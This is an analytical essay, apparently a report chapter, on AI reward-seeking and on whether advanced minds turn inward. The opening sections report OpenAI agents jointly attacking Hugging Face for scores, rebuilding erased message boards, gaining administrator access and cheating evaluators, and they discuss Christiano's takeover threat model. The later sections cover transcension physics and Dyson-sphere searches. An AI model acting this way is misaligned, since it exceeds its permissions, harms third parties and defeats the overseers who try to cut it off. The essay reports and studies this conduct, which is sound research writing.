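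The agents still acted to protect their own scores, though. One took down an experiment minutes before submitting its answer because the risk to its own result seemed too high. Another justified a sacrifice on the grounds that its chances were probably close to zero anyway. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate, which may explain much of the cooperation. Developers that want AI systems to work in teams will probably do the same, so giving each agent a separate reward would be a weak barrier to a joint attack.

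### What happened when people cut them off

There is a little evidence about how the agents responded to losing access. Early on July 12, many of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. One of the remaining agents concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. Another told the group that its login no longer worked.

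These responses look like those of workers who have lost a tool. METR describes no agent treating the people at Hugging Face as an enemy to defeat, though the agents may not have realised that people had shut them out. Removing their access also didn't make them give up. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on July 6, and agents had built new ones by the end of July 8. On July 13, as the attack on Hugging Face wound down, agents gained administrator access to the internal OpenAI system that hosted their messages. METR isn't sure whether or how they used it.

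Hindustan Times, citing Reuters, reports that other OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to an open German-language wiki for programmers since May. OpenAI said the edits were unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether training makes models want high scores

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed the attack in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to the summary he and Wiblin published with the lectures, he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He also thinks that punishing a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly.

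El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports his explanation that models receive high reward for good results, which encourages them both to cheat and to try to cover it up. Hindustan Times quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that when a model's result passes an automatic check, training reinforces every step that led to it, including any cheating.

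Suppose a model works honestly on half its attempts at a hard task and cheats on the other half. Honest work passes the check one time in ten, and cheating passes nine times in ten. Nine in ten of the attempts that training reinforces will then be cheats. Toner says developers use so many graded tasks that they can't examine each one for loopholes. They also train models to persist, and a persistent model given an impossible task will look for a way to cheat.

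Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main things missing were an ambition to take over completely and a view of people as obstacles. He expects that more capable systems could come to see people as the biggest obstacle, and would then prefer them to be distracted or to rely on systems the AI had already tampered with. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that such a system could also recruit human allies and make it unclear who was causing the trouble.

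This is close to Cohen's conclusion about reward-maximising agents, but Christiano starts from the behaviour of trained models. He puts the chance of a takeover at about even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He says no quantitative model supports any particular number, so the estimate is his own opinion.

The economist Daron Acemoglu explains the same events without supposing that models want anything. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times), he argues that developers train models too hard on narrow measures, such as the share of tasks completed, which distorts the models' behaviour in ways nobody intended. He compares the result to a car with a powerful engine and faulty steering and brakes. He suspects that each round of training on a narrow measure can damage a model's performance elsewhere, but concedes that nobody can know this for sure.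 His account fits Turner's argument that training by reward need not produce a desire for reward.

Many agents held back a flag they could have submitted because they expected a scorer they had never seen to reject it, and then tried to find out what that scorer would accept. This is some evidence for Christiano. If training had left them only with habits of cheating, they would probably have used the first cheat that seemed to work. Instead, they seem to have pursued a score by whatever means they thought would work. They also did this in an evaluation that OpenAI ran to measure the models, so they may never have been rewarded in training for a high score on it.

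It isn't conclusive, because the instructions said that agents would fail if they used the wrong method, so an agent that wanted to look as though it had followed the instructions would have behaved the same way. Some agents also gave up their own chances in order to help others, which fits poorly with a model that wants only a high score for itself. A desire for high scores may have been one motive among several.

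The difference between the two explanations would matter a great deal for a superintelligence. Acemoglu recommends better measures and narrower jobs, which might remove most of the problem if his explanation is right. If Christiano is right, a more capable model would have a reason to protect its score from anyone who could lower it, including the people trying to correct its training.

The agents' written reasoning can't settle this. It may leave out things that influenced them, and METR's researchers could read only a small part of it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. METR says that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying and might have misled the researchers without their noticing. Christiano points out that models can recognise a test and change their behaviour to suit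 the evaluator, so even a later test that found no problem would be hard to interpret.

### Models with nothing to do

When models have no score to pursue, some of them seem to turn inward more. For *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider gave language-model agents a memory and ran them in a continuous loop without a task. He saw three patterns across 18 sessions with six frontier models. Some agents worked over many cycles on projects they set themselves, some investigated their own thinking, and others developed theories about their own nature. Some models followed the same pattern in every session.

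Some agents turned inward, in a loose sense, by studying themselves, but others started projects of their own. The study has too few sessions per model to give precise frequencies for any of the patterns, but it does show that models without a task don't all do the same thing. Szeider also had the models assess this behaviour in themselves and others. Their assessments differed in consistent ways, which is a reason for caution about what any model says about its inner life.

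Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, describes open-ended conversations between two copies of the model that moved from philosophy to effusive gratitude and then to spiritual themes. Many ended in strings of emoji or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to drift towards. In 90–100% of the interactions, the two copies soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. Anthropic also counted words in 200 such conversations, each 30 turns long, and "consciousness" appeared in all of them.

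The conversations involved no reward for the models to increase, so the rat pressing its lever is a poor comparison. A simpler explanation is that each copy builds on what the other has just written, so a slight preference for warm, reflective conversation could produce the whole effect. If every message were only 10% more effusive than the one before, 30 messages would make the conversation about 17 times as effusive. Two copies of the same model also have the same leanings, so neither is likely to change the subject.

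Anthropic's automated tests produced a result that is harder to dismiss. Even when the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions drifted into this state within 50 turns. A model can therefore drift away from its work even without a shortcut. But these were long conversations with another AI, and drifting did not keep the model from getting anything it was pursuing. The July agents were pursuing a score, and many of them continued for days.

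Neither study tested whether a model would defend the state it had drifted into. In the open-ended conversations, the two copies could only talk to each other and had no way to continue after the researchers stopped the conversation.

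## The transcension hypothesis and the physics of dense computation

A civilisation could turn inward even if it had no reward to tamper with, because small, dense machines might think better than large, scattered ones. The futurist John Smart makes the best-known case for this in *The transcension hypothesis*, a 2012 article in Acta Astronautica. He offers it partly as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the question of why we have seen no sign of other civilisations.

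### Smart's argument

Smart starts from biology. Identical twins differ in many unpredictable details, such as their fingerprints, but they mature and age in much the same way. He calls the unpredictable part evolution and the predictable part development. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2011), he estimates that only about 2–5% of the genes in complex organisms guide development. He thinks the universe may work similarly. Two universes that began with the same physical constants would produce different species and technologies, but their civilisations would pass through the same stages.

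He then proposes a stage that every civilisation would reach, based on where the most complex things have appeared. Matter filled the early universe. Galaxies came later, then stars with planets, then life on the surface of a planet, then people in cities. Self-aware computers may be next, and they would take up only a small part of those cities. Smart calls this trend "STEM compression", because he thinks leading systems do more and more with less space, time, energy and matter.

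If the trend continues as far as physics allows, it ends in something like a black hole. Smart thinks a black hole could supply energy and work as a powerful lens. It could also carry a civilisation into the far future, where it might merge with others that had done the same.

The kind of civilisation John Smart describes would still want to learn about the real universe. He told Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XI* that many people mistakenly take him to mean a retreat into "full virtuality", which he says never happens in complex systems.

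Smart doesn't expect such a civilisation to broadcast, though. Messages between stars take years to arrive, and he expects civilisations to transcend so soon after developing radio that only close neighbours could hold a conversation. They could send one-way messages or probes, but he argues that these would make the receivers develop more like the senders. Because each civilisation can learn only a limited amount, he sees more value in many learning separately and comparing results later. He therefore expects advanced minds to adopt an ethical rule against one-way contact, and doubts that such contact would be worthwhile anyway.

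Parts of this idea are much older. In 1933 the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky suggested that advanced beings might be leaving us alone until we were ready to meet them. The cosmologist John Barrow's 1998 scale, described in Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2023), ranks civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from everyday objects down to the structure of space and time. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) treats Smart's idea as one variation on a "transcendence hypothesis", in which civilisations turn into something we wouldn't recognise.

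### Signal delay

A fast mind has a good physical reason to be compact. No signal travels faster than light, which takes about 3 nanoseconds to travel a metre and 42 milliseconds to travel the length of the Earth's diameter. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) reports the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a computer running at 10 gigahertz, or 10 billion steps a second. Light travels just over an inch between steps, so if the computer's parts need one another's latest results at every step, they can't be much further apart than that.

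The same computer would take about 33 steps while a signal crossed a metre, and about 425 million while a signal covered the Earth's diameter. It would have to wait more than eight years for a reply from the nearest star. A single mind spread across a galaxy would therefore think very slowly about anything that involved the whole mind.

But many tasks don't need constant communication. A system looking for new drugs could have a million computers test different molecules and collect the results a week later, so distance would hardly matter. Signal delay also limits the size of each mind but not the number of minds, so a system could fill a galaxy with compact computers that rarely communicated.

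### The energy cost of erasing a bit

Energy gives a second reason to value efficiency, though a less convenient one for Smart. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. At temperature $T$ it is

$$E = kT \ln 2,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. The cost is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit at 3 K, close to the temperature of deep space, takes a hundredth of the energy needed at 300 K, roughly room temperature.

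The difficulty is getting rid of the heat. A machine in space can cool itself only by radiating heat, and the rate per square metre rises with the fourth power of its temperature. At 3 K it radiates very little, and it also absorbs heat from the cosmic microwave background, which is at about 2.7 K.

| | At 300 K | At 3 K |
|---|---|---|
| Least heat per bit erased | $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules | $2.9 \times 10^{-23}$ joules |
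| Bits that one kilowatt can erase per second | $3.5 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Surface needed to radiate one kilowatt | 2.2 square metres | about 680 square kilometres |

The cold machine gets 100 times as much computing from its kilowatt, but it needs about 300 million times as much surface area. A civilisation should therefore build a huge, cold machine to get the most computation from each joule, but a small one, which will run hot, to think as fast as possible. Smart's "STEM compression" assumes that savings in space, time and energy go together, but here saving energy takes more space and time.

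Wright (2023) explains in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that putting a refrigerator inside a small machine doesn't help, because the temperature at which the machine finally releases its heat is what matters. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K to 300 K. The machine then has to radiate 100 joules for every joule it released inside, which cancels the whole saving from running cold.

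Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which can run each step backwards, could in principle avoid most erasures, so it might compute densely with much less heat. It would still have to erase some information whenever it corrected an error, and it would generally have to run slowly to keep heat to a minimum.

Wright applies the thermodynamics to Dyson spheres, which are hypothetical structures that surround a star and capture its light. A larger sphere is cooler and so does more computing with the same starlight, but *Dyson Spheres* (2020) calls the returns strongly diminishing. The sphere's temperature falls as the fourth root of its area, so the rate of computing rises only as the fourth root, and a builder would need 16 times the area to double it. (Wright's later paper adds a factor of 4/3 that the earlier one left out of the rate, but this doesn't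 change the comparison.) Wright concludes that the best use of a limited mass is generally a very small, hot sphere.

This is weaker support for Smart than it first appears, because it favours small machines but also gives a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible a strong reason to spread. Suppose a civilisation has built one small sphere and then acquires 15 times as much additional material. Using all of it to enlarge the sphere would only double the computing, while building the same sphere around 15 more stars would give 16 times the computing, leaving aside the resources the journey would use.

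### Lloyd's limit

Landauer's formula says how much energy computing uses up. It doesn't say how fast a given piece of matter could compute. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. According to quantum mechanics, a system with average energy $E$ can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. The most energy that a kilogram of matter can provide is $mc^2$, or about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, which gives

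$$\frac{2mc^2}{\pi\hbar} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{50} \text{ operations per second.}$$

Lloyd imagines a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop" that reaches this limit and stores about $10^{31}$ bits. To use its full memory, it would have to turn all its matter into energy, and from outside it would look like a plasma at around a billion degrees. In Edge's *HOW FAST, HOW SMALL, AND HOW POWERFUL?*, Lloyd compares this to a thermonuclear explosion and says that packaging problems alone make the limit unlikely to be reached. If nothing held the plasma in, it would radiate about as much power as the Sun and run out of energy in less than a nanosecond.

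The limit leaves an extraordinary amount of room for improvement, but it isn't a design for a computer. The philosopher Clément Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) repeats Lloyd's estimate that computers would reach the limit by 2205 if Moore's law continued. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes what engineers have managed with silicon. It gives no reason to think that anyone can build a computer out of a contained explosion.

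Less extreme machines also have trouble with heat as they become denser. Doubling the width of a solid computer gives it eight times as much hardware but only four times as much surface, so each square metre has to remove twice as much heat. Pumping coolant through the middle helps, but the coolant must release the heat somewhere. A machine that looks compact may therefore depend on large radiators, a river or an ocean.

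### Computing with black holes

Signal delay also limits Lloyd's laptop. Each bit can flip about $10^{19}$ times a second, or roughly three billion times while light crosses the litre, so the laptop can reach its full speed only on work that splits into a great many separate parts. If its kilogram of matter could be compressed into a black hole with a radius of about $1.5 \times 10^{-27}$ metres, it could work on a single chain of steps, because a signal would go around the black hole in about the time it took to flip a bit.

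However, the compressed computer would perform the same number of operations per second as before, because that number depends only on its energy. It would also have far less memory, about $4 \times 10^{16}$ bits instead of $10^{31}$. A black hole is therefore the limit only for computation in which each step depends on the last.

A further problem is that small black holes don't last. Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974 that black holes give off heat and slowly evaporate, and that smaller ones are hotter and disappear sooner. His formulas give these values for a black hole in otherwise empty space:

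| Mass | Radius | Temperature | Time to evaporate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | $1.5 \times 10^{-27}$ metres | about $10^{23}$ K | less than $10^{-16}$ seconds |
| The Earth | 9 millimetres | 0.02 K | over $10^{50}$ years |
| The Sun | 3 kilometres | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ K | over $10^{67}$ years |

A one-kilogram black hole would release the energy of a 21-megaton bomb almost at once. One with the mass of the Sun would be stable, but nothing that falls in can come back out with the answer. Most physicists now think the information eventually escapes in the black hole's radiation, in a very scrambled form. Even if they are right, a user would have to wait an extremely long time and then work out how to read it.

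Some of what Smart says about black holes rests on well-tested physics. Astronomers have observed many objects that behave as black holes should, and clocks run more slowly in stronger gravity. A civilisation hovering close to a black hole would therefore see events in the outside universe speed up. In theory, it could also extract energy from a spinning black hole, as Roger Penrose proposed, and dump waste heat into a large one, which would be very cold. Nobody has done either, and nobody has detected Hawking radiation from a black hole in space.

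The rest is conjecture. No one knows how to program a black hole, although physicists discuss the possibility, as in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations* (2023). Vidal goes further and considers "hypercomputers", which would solve problems no ordinary computer can. These may be possible in theory near slowly rotating black holes or in other special arrangements of space and time. Smart's suggestions that black holes might produce new universes or bring civilisations together are even more speculative.

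Slow clocks may also be a disadvantage. Where time ran at a thousandth of its normal rate, a machine would do a thousandth as much computing per outside year. It would also have less time to react to danger, because an attack that took a day to arrive by outside clocks would give it only about a minute and a half. A system that cared about protecting its hardware might prefer to stay further out, or leave guards there.

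The nearest known black hole is about 1,600 light-years away. A civilisation that wanted to use a natural one would first have to become spacefaring, which is hard to reconcile with a hypothesis that civilisations go inward instead of outward. Otherwise it would have to make a black hole, which nobody knows how to do.

### From a trend to a law

Compact computing has real physical advantages, but they don't establish that every advanced mind will choose it. Smart bases that claim on the analogy with development, which is a much weaker argument than the one from physics.

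Embryos develop reliably because natural selection has acted on their ancestors for billions of years. For the universe to develop in the same sense, it would need ancestors too, and some process that favoured universes whose civilisations transcend. Smart thinks this is plausible because several cosmologists have suggested that universes reproduce, but there is no evidence that they do. He concedes in his 2011 essay that today's science may be unable to prove the hypothesis.

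Smart's history of ever smaller places also has a simpler explanation. Planets form inside galaxies and cities are built on planets, so each new kind of thing had to start in a small part of what was already there. It often spread afterwards. Life covered the Earth's surface, and people settled almost all of the land. Smart acknowledges these expansions but calls them brief and limited, because each continues only until the system reaches its limits or produces the next level of complexity. That may be true of everything so far, but it is weak evidence that a civilisation with good spacecraft would stop at one planet, since the next limit might be the edge of the galaxy.

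All the later steps in the history come from one planet, and the last few come from one species. Engineers shrank transistors to make the cheaper, faster computers that people wanted. A mind with different goals might have no use for more thinking after a certain point. For example, an agent that wants 100 real paperclips to last forever has more need to protect them than to build a faster computer.

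The hypothesis also requires nearly everyone to make the same choice. Smart calls civilisations that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures" and expects them to be very rare. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that a civilisation isn't a single agent. If 99.999% of 10 billion individuals turned inward, 100,000 would be left, and one of them might send out machines that copy themselves from star to star. Another reader replied that slower, less capable minds would never displace faster ones. That may be true where they compete for the same resources, but the slower minds could still expand into places the faster ones had chosen not to go.

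The objection has less force against a lone superintelligence, which could have a single set of priorities and prevent anyone from acting on different ones. But its choice would depend on its own goals, so a general tendency among civilisations would be weak evidence of what it would do.

A civilisation could also turn inward and still spread out. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that a rational civilisation might do most of its computing in a few efficient places while sending inexpensive probes, archives and seed systems to nearby stars as a precaution. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) describes a scenario in which whole populations of miniaturised minds travel in small, slow probes that would be almost impossible to detect. The minds could run their clocks slowly to make the journey seem shorter. Such civilisations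 would be miniaturised in Smart's sense but would still travel beyond their home systems.

Efficient computing also doesn't have to mean using less energy. If engineers cut the energy needed for each operation to a hundredth, and users then run 10,000 times as many operations, total energy use rises a hundredfold. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines were helping to increase Britain's use of coal. A superintelligence that wanted as many simulated lives as possible would likewise use every gain in efficiency to run more of them.

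### Those left behind

If a superintelligence moved into dense computation, people who didn't follow it would have to live beside it, at least at first. Smart is optimistic about how it would treat them. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) predicts that people will increasingly merge with machine intelligence, and that it will be more ethical, empathic and self-restrained than biological life could be. He bases this partly on books by Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, which argue that people have become more self-restrained over history. He admits that there is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs.

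Even if Pinker and Bregman are right, their evidence is about people, who depend on one another and share many feelings. A machine far more capable than people might not need them. One commenter on Smart's essay doubted that people would merge with robots, and wondered whether the robots would be wise or just better versions of today's profit-seeking corporations.

A machine that ignored people completely could still harm them, because the heat from its computing would warm the planet they shared. The astronomer Avi Loeb told Universe Today that even the most advanced civilisation can't avoid producing waste, since thermodynamics requires it.

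Averaged over the whole surface of the Earth, day and night, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre at the top of the atmosphere. Computation that released 1% as much heat would add

$$0.01 \times 340 = 3.4 \text{ watts per square metre.}$$

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds a little under 4 watts of heating per square metre, which climate scientists expect to warm the Earth by about 3°C in the long run. The computers would therefore warm the Earth by more than half as much, without emitting any gas.

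Across the whole Earth, 3.4 watts per square metre comes to about 1,700 terawatts, close to 90 times the roughly 20 terawatts that people use for everything today. At 3% growth a year, energy use would reach that level in about 150 years. If a superintelligence doubled energy use every year, it would get there in less than seven. Making the computers more efficient wouldn't reduce the heat if the system used the savings to run more of them, because every watt they use still ends up as heat.

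The calculation assumes that the energy is new to the Earth's surface, for example from fusion or from satellites that beam power down. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. But to collect that much power, even perfect panels would have to intercept 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and realistic ones would need several times the area. If the panels were all on land, which covers about 29% of the Earth, even perfect ones would take up several per cent of the land and compete with farms and forests.

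The system could move its computers into space. This would remove the heat problem on Earth, and the system might do it anyway if it wanted cold surroundings or more sunlight. It could still affect people if it grew large enough. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick, built around the Sun at the Earth's distance, would need roughly the mass of the Earth, so building it would mean taking apart planets. The smaller, hotter spheres he favours would need less material, but they would sit between the Earth and the Sun. If one were complete, the Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but mostly as infrared radiation, which plants can't use to grow.

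## Astronomical evidence: what a silent sky says about inward-turning civilisations

If another civilisation had built a sphere around its star, astronomers could look for the sphere's infrared radiation. The Milky Way is also old enough for many civilisations to have arisen, whether or not they survived. Astronomical searches therefore provide evidence about Smart's hypothesis and, more loosely, about what very capable systems do in the long run.

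### The Fermi paradox

According to Universe Today, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" when the conversation turned to aliens over lunch with colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between high estimates of the number of civilisations and the lack of any sign of them. In 1975 Michael Hart strengthened it by comparing the galaxy's age with the time needed to settle it. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy's disc, about 100,000 light-years wide, in 10 million years. The galaxy is roughly 10 billion years old, a thousand times longer than the crossing would take.

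Smart proposes that the older civilisations turned inward. As Universe Today explains, they needn't be rare or have destroyed themselves, because technology would have changed them into something we can't recognise with ordinary searches. But almost any explanation of the paradox has to predict silence, so the hypothesis needs predictions that rival explanations don't make.

### Smart's predictions

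Smart predicts that every civilisation's radar, radio and television signals leak into space for a while and then stop, "without exception", as intelligent machines emerge. Signs of the civilisation's planets and their atmospheres should disappear later. He also expects a "galactic transcension zone", an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable region from which the oldest civilisations have already vanished. Astronomers should find far fewer planets with signs of life in that zone than further out.

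None of this has been properly tested. Astronomers have never confirmed a leaked signal from another civilisation, so they can't check whether such signals stop. They haven't confirmed life on any other planet either, so they can't compare the inner ring with the rest.

Finding no leakage at all is roughly what the hypothesis predicts, because the leaky period would be so short. Suppose a million civilisations had arisen in the galaxy at random times over the past 5 billion years, and each leaked signals for 200 years. The average number leaking at any moment would be

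$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 200}{5{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.04.$$

Even a perfect radio telescope would usually find nothing, just as it would if no other civilisation had ever existed.

A signal that stopped would be ambiguous too, since its senders might have switched to cables or died out. Supernovae could also explain a shortage of living planets in the inner galaxy, where stars are closer together and planets could be sterilised more often. The disappearance of a whole planet would be much harder to explain in another way, but astronomers would have to be observing that planet to detect it.

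### Searches for waste heat

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilisation using much of its star's light would have to radiate that energy away as infrared. Astronomers usually rank such civilisations on the scale Nikolai Kardashev introduced in 1964. A Type I civilisation uses about as much power as the starlight that falls on its planet, a Type II uses all the light of its star, and a Type III uses most of the starlight in its galaxy.

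Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looked for Type III civilisations. Their project, G-HAT, used data from WISE, an infrared all-sky survey telescope in space whose images show about 100,000 galaxies as more than points of light. The researchers removed false detections and obvious foreground objects, then inspected images of about 76,000 sources by eye. They found no galaxy turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation. Fifty galaxies were bright enough in the infrared to be consistent with turning more than 50% of their starlight into it, but dust warmed by young stars can produce the same glow.

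*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), an earlier paper in the series, argued more boldly from a first look at the data that no level of technology gives easy access to "free" energy, since no civilisation seems to be outshining its galaxy. That follows only if civilisations exist that would want to use so much energy.

A newer analysis sets much lower limits. In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) calculated the most waste heat that technology could be producing in each of 19,617 nearby galaxies. For machines running at 150 to 600 K, the typical limit was 1.7–2.9% of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way.

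They also estimated how common the brightest systems could be. If a fraction $f$ of galaxies had one, the chance that a sample of $N$ galaxies contained none would be

$$(1-f)^N \approx e^{-fN}.$$

This falls to 5% when $fN$ is about 3. A sample of 19,617 galaxies therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 6,500 has such a system.

The calculation assumes that the search found no galaxy-wide civilisations, which is hard to be sure of. Huang and colleagues first removed galaxies whose colours suggested intense star formation or an active black hole, and they acknowledge that a galaxy-wide civilisation could have the same colours. They report that putting these galaxies back hardly changes the limit. But they started with about 22,400 galaxies, so if ten of the removed galaxies had civilisations, the true share would be about 1 in 2,200.

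### Seven candidates near the Sun

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years for partial Dyson spheres and picked out seven candidates. All were small red stars that seemed to give off 7–17% of their energy as unexplained infrared radiation. Young stars often have warm dust around them that emits infrared, but these stars showed no obvious signs of youth.

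The weak point was the low resolution of WISE's images, which at longer wavelengths blur together anything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds. A dusty galaxy far behind a star can therefore look like heat from the star itself. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. Sharper radio observations later showed that the source near G was an active galaxy in the background. They detected no radio emission at the star's position, and so no sign of leakage from a civilisation there.

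In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the other six candidates and three later additions, H, I and J. They measured whether the infrared light came from the star's exact position and searched deeper images for faint neighbours. They found strong evidence of a background source for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, marginal evidence for E, F, H and J, and no obvious sign of one for D or I.

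Images from the James Webb Space Telescope then settled the cases of candidates D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in a later paper also titled *Project Hephaistos*, report that a distant galaxy appears about one arcsecond from each star. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, D's star supplies only about 2% of the light and the galaxy supplies the rest. A Dyson sphere at the expected temperature would have been less than 0.01 arcseconds across, far too small for the telescope to separate from its star. Of the ten candidates, only candidate I shows no sign of a background source, but D had shown none either before the new images.

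Zackrisson, who worked on both papers, also explains how the original estimate went wrong. The chance of a bright infrared galaxy lying close enough to a given star to confuse WISE was about 1.2 in 100,000. The 2024 team applied this to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three chance alignments. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a background galaxy made them look brighter. Applied to all 5 million stars, the same chance gives about 60 alignments. Other checks would have rejected many of those, so 60 is too high, but a large search can easily produce a few convincing false alarms. Zackrisson and colleagues think that faint, dusty galaxies could explain all seven original candidates, though nobody has yet counted these galaxies.

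### Which inward-turning civilisations the searches could find

A civilisation's waste heat depends on how much energy it uses, regardless of whether that energy powers spacecraft or simulated worlds. Searches for waste heat can therefore detect some kinds of inward-turning civilisations.

| What the civilisation does | What the searches would find |
|---|---|
| Runs warm computers on most of its galaxy's starlight | A very strong infrared glow, which G-HAT did not find |
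| Runs warm computers on a tenth of one nearby star's light | An infrared excess that is easy to confuse with a background galaxy |
| Uses as much power as the sunlight reaching the Earth | Nothing, because this is about a two-billionth of the star's output |
| Releases its heat at a few kelvin, or into a black hole | Little or nothing at the wavelengths WISE observed |

These results count against a superintelligence that fills its galaxy with computers to simulate as many chess games as possible, or at least show that such systems are rare or haven't had time to spread far. They provide almost no evidence about one that is content with the resources of a single planet.

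The limits on whole galaxies are also looser than they sound as percentages. Huang and colleagues found a typical limit at 300 K of about 500 million times the Sun's output. A galaxy could contain hundreds of millions of complete Dyson spheres around Sun-like stars without exceeding it.

WISE would miss very cold machines, but other telescopes could detect some of them. Huang and colleagues cite 2016 work by Brian Lacki showing that galaxy-sized machines far below 100 K would conflict with microwave observations. A single cold machine could still go unnoticed, as could a civilisation near a black hole. Smart expects mature civilisations to be near black holes, so the failed searches are not evidence against his hypothesis.

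### One exception would be enough

The main objection to Smart's answer is that a single faction within a civilisation, or a single civilisation among many, could break the silence it predicts by sending out self-copying probes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* raises this objection against all explanations in which nobody expands. Advanced civilisations needn't share values, and a single old one could seed a large region over millions of years.

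The strength of this objection depends on how many civilisations there have been. If each one independently has a 99.9% chance of turning inward for good, the chance that all $N$ do so is $0.999^N$. This is 99% for ten civilisations, 37% for 1,000, and less than 1 in 20,000 for 10,000. If each contains several factions with their own spacecraft, $N$ is larger. With only ten civilisations the objection is weak, but then rarity already explains much of the silence, which leaves less for transcension to explain.

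Smart replies that the process is universal, as in his analogy with embryos. This challenges the calculation's assumption that civilisations are independent of one another. If the same physical law pushed every civilisation inward, adding more civilisations wouldn't make an exception more likely, just as building more engines doesn't make a perpetual motion machine more likely.

But interstellar probes, unlike perpetual motion, are physically possible. Smart needs a law about what civilisations do with abilities they have, and he hasn't shown that there is one. The comparison with embryos also breaks down, because an embryo that fails to develop usually dies. A civilisation that failed to transcend could go on building spacecraft, and its descendants might eventually outnumber everyone who had turned inward.

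Smart expects young civilisations to produce brief broadcasts or subtle engineering in small parts of a few galaxies before they mature. A self-copying probe from that period wouldn't stop just because its makers had lost interest in outer space. Someone would have to find it and stop it, and a civilisation that did this would still be active in outer space.

### Waiting for a colder universe

In 2017, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed a different kind of withdrawal, the aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer counterpart of hibernation. Under this hypothesis, advanced civilisations have already explored much of the universe and are now mostly inactive, waiting for it to cool.

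They wait because Landauer's limit falls with temperature. As the universe expands, its background radiation will eventually cool from about 2.7 K to around $10^{-30}$ K. According to the proposal, a civilisation that saved its energy until then could use it to erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the proposal overlooks other ways to get rid of a computer's disorder. Erasing a bit moves its disorder somewhere else, but not necessarily into the background radiation. A tank with all its gas on one side is an ordered system, and a computer could use up some of that order to reset its memory. Erasing one bit uses up one bit of order at any temperature, so waiting doesn't reduce the amount needed. The universe today has enormous stores of such order. Bennett and his colleagues accept that the background might be the only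 place left to put disorder in the very distant future, but a civilisation has no need to stay idle until then.

That seems to remove the main reason for waiting. Waiting also wastes resources, because stars are burning their fuel now and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. A civilisation that wanted to save energy for later would have a reason to put the stars out, but we still see them shining.

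Aestivation also faces the problem of exceptions, since one civilisation that stayed awake could use the resources the others were saving. The sleepers would need automatic guards to prevent this. Like the self-rewarding systems Cohen describes, the sleepers might do little most of the time and still be dangerous to anyone who touched their supplies.

### Computing at home and sending probes

Sergey Ivliev, the independent researcher who drafted *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* with the help of AI tools, argues that once AI systems can run industry in space without much supervision, backups around other stars become inexpensive insurance, even for a civilisation that computes mostly at home. They are worth having if

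$$pV > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation without backups, $V$ is how much the civilisation values its survival and its knowledge, and $c$ is the cost of the backups as a share of its energy budget.

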